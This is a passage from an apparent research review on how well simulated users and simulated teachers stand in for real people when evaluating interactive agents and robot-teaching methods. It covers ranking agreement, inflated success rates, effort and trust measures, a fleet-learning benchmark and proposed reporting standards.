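*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated users more directly, using AI agents that build things such as web apps and games with a user's guidance. The users act much like teachers, inspecting the result and asking for corrections. The study used 351 real sessions to check whether six simulated users would rank the agents as real users had. Each agent's score was how often users accepted its work or were content to stop, minus how often they corrected or rejected it.

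To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five agents form ten pairs. If the simulated users reverse one pair, τ is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

One simulated user best reproduced the reference ranking of agents, but a different one behaved most like real people on two other tests. These compared its general behaviour with that of real users and checked whether it kept to an individual user's goals, requirements and manner. Researchers therefore can't assume that a more lifelike teacher will give a more accurate ranking, or the reverse. A language model labelled the reactions of both the real and the simulated users, so any bias in its labels could affect both the reference ranking and the simulated one and make them agree too well.

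Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also deliberately damaged simulated users to test whether existing quality checks would detect the damage. In one case, they told the simulated user to excuse a particular agent's errors. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four earlier sets of checks detected it. Some combined scores were higher for simulated users that approved broken work.

The choice of language model to play the simulated user can change a test's result. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent's success rate differed by almost 9 percentage points depending on which of two versions of Claude played the user. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tested one assistant on 90 cooking episodes, the assistant helped the simulated user finish in time in 28.9 per cent of episodes with one model playing the user and in 2.2 per cent with another. If two papers test their methods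 with different simulated users, the difference between their results may come mostly from the users rather than the methods.

Simulated users also tend to be too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers, which gave more information at the start and complained less. On a scale of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while one group of people scored 92.7 against the others. The main comparison used only one agent, so it shows that simulation can inflate success rates but not that it changes which agent performs best.

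These results come from conversations and do not cover the physical work of teaching a robot. The same concern appeared earlier in robotics, where *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) noted that results with simulated oracles can differ from results with people and called for research into what makes human feedback different.

### What a simulated teacher can measure

Researchers can use a simulated teacher to count the inputs a method needs, then convert that count into time if they know how long each input takes a person. Both steps can mislead. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) allowed rating methods and comparison methods the same number of simulated answers, but noted that a person would have to assess twice as many attempts for the comparisons. If each attempt lasts ten seconds, 100 ratings take about 17 minutes of watching and 100 comparisons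 take about 33.

A simulated teacher also answers every question instantly, however hard it would be for a person. In B-Pref's experiments with the four-legged robot, the best query-selection methods asked about whatever the learner was most uncertain of, but they also produced more pairs that the equal teacher could not separate. Bıyık and colleagues found that people have difficulty judging near-identical options, so the simulation captured the benefit of these queries but not the extra effort they would require from a human teacher.

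*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared simulated teachers that gave advice about single situations with simulated teachers that gave general rules. Both kinds provided the same amount of information, so the comparison was fair to the learning algorithms. But the teachers that gave rules started with a complete set, which a person would first have to think of.

Even word counts can depend on which model simulates the user. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, simulated users averaged between 147 and 424 words per episode with the same assistant. Changing the user model could therefore almost triple a measure of effort based on word count.

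These counts don't measure how demanding the teaching feels or how much the teacher trusts the robot. A program could arguably simulate those too, by filling in a NASA-TLX questionnaire or by raising and lowering a trust score as the robot succeeds and fails.

Some evidence supports this reply. Synthetic TLX correctly predicted that altered versions of a task would be harder than the plain one, and Bhat and colleagues used a simulated trust score to plan their experiment. *COGENT* (2026) goes further by checking a simulated user against both what people do and the states they report. If simulated ratings matched human ones across a wide range of teaching methods, they could help researchers decide which methods to try on people.

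The existing evidence doesn't support replacing people with simulated teachers. Synthetic TLX was unreliable at ranking two altered versions of a task, which is closer to the comparison researchers need. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked people and models to fill in the same survey, which included a question about the effort of answering. The model they examined most closely rated the experience higher than people did, especially for how human the agent seemed and willingness to use it again. In a separate attempt to make a simulated user more realistic, describing these differences in its instructions improved some of its behaviour but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6.

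*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) explains that a model of users, fitted to their behaviour with a few existing systems, must also hold for systems they have never used. Similarly, a workload model fitted to data on joysticks and hand guiding would have to predict how demanding people would find a new teaching method. Researchers could check its predictions only by asking people, which would require the study they had hoped to avoid.

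Trust is even harder to simulate, because it concerns what a person will risk. A program can output a trust score of 0.9, but it risks nothing if the robot makes a mistake. The score is a prediction about people, so it needs to be checked like any other prediction.

### The fleet-learning benchmark

Simulated teachers are most useful for comparisons when different laboratories use the same ones. Hoque and colleagues released the Interactive Fleet Learning Benchmark with Fleet-DAgger because they knew of no common test for interactive learning methods. The benchmark is free software with three parts that researchers can replace independently: the robots' learning algorithm, the supervisor who helps them, and the rule that assigns supervisors to robots.

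The benchmark includes the walking and cube-turning tasks from the Fleet-DAgger experiments. Its supervisors are programs already trained to do each task well. The Fleet-DAgger researchers averaged three runs for each rule. An intervention lasted at least five timesteps, and standing a fallen robot back up took exactly five.

The researchers tracked four results over time: completed tasks, resets by a supervisor, time that robots spent stuck while waiting for a reset, and return on human effort (ROHE). Reporting them separately is useful because a rule can do well on one and badly on another. In the cube task, the new rule had the highest ROHE but needed more resets than the other rules. A laboratory where someone has to walk over to the robot for each reset might prefer another rule.

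The simulated supervisors are all identical, always know what every robot is doing and move between robots without delay. This probably inflates the results of rules that often reassign supervisors. Unlike people, the simulated supervisors also choose their actions consistently.

This last difference showed up when two people supervised four real robot arms that pushed blocks. If a block has to move up and to the left, a person may push it in either direction first, and both orders are equally good. A robot that learns from this person will be uncertain which push comes next, so a rule based on uncertainty will make it call for help unnecessarily. Hoque and colleagues concluded that such a rule suits real supervisors less well than programs. They also found it harder to train robots to estimate risk from camera images, so people's inconsistency may explain only part of the new rule's smaller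 lead.

The software can also connect to controls for remote human supervisors. Researchers could therefore test the benchmark's simulated supervisors directly by running the same rules with both simulated and human supervisors and comparing the two rankings.

### Making studies comparable

A shared benchmark fixes the tasks and the simulated teachers, but studies with people vary in many more ways. Baraka and colleagues report that some researchers test with perfect experts, some with noisy simulated users, and others with novices or specialists, in a laboratory or online. Without standard metrics and benchmarks, the results are hard to compare. They propose a common set of measures for teaching and learning that would suit most kinds of system, and they want researchers to estimate what a robot could learn as well as what it has learned so far.

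Studies of interaction are also hard to repeat because people and conditions differ. Baraka and colleagues recommend standard protocols, simulated trials and open records of what teachers and robots did. Other researchers could use these records to study how teacher and learner affected each other, if the field agrees on how to store and share them. The records are of limited use for training other robots because each correction responds to one robot's mistake.

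Shared records would also let readers check the measures of effort. With a log of when each intervention began and ended, a reader could calculate the supervisor's burden for any switching time, or count the failed attempts that the original paper left out.

A third challenge is the lack of long-term evaluation, because teachers also get better with practice. Suppose one method takes 30 minutes on the first day and 5 minutes on every later day, while another always takes 15. A one-day study would favour the second method, but after five days the first would have taken 50 minutes in total and the second 75. A short study can also miss boredom or fatigue that grows with a method that seemed pleasant at first.

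To limit the cost of human studies, Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that researchers use simulated users to compare all their systems, then have people do a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every area. The researchers would report whether the ranking of the systems and the main conclusions stayed the same. The people who help improve a simulated user should not also be used to test it. The proposal concerns conversational agents, but it would work equally well for robot teaching.

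Researchers have adopted some shared tools. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's imperfect teachers to a setting where users judge one clip at a time. Baraka and colleagues have set up an online portal that links to data and software. Researchers have made less progress on a common way of reporting human studies, and in 2025 Baraka and colleagues were still calling for standard measures and protocols.

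Combined, these proposals would have a paper on a teaching method report at least:

- who the teachers were, including their number and experience, or the exact program and settings that simulated them
- the tasks, interface, instructions, amount of practice and rule for stopping
- the robot's success at a stated amount of feedback, and how far it falls when the teacher makes mistakes
- the number and type of inputs, how much the teacher had to watch for each one, and the total time
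- workload and trust as reported by people, separate from any simulated ratings
- whether the ranking of methods held when people replaced the simulated teachers
- how long the study lasted, and whether the results changed as teachers gained experience
- where other researchers can find the software and the records of each session
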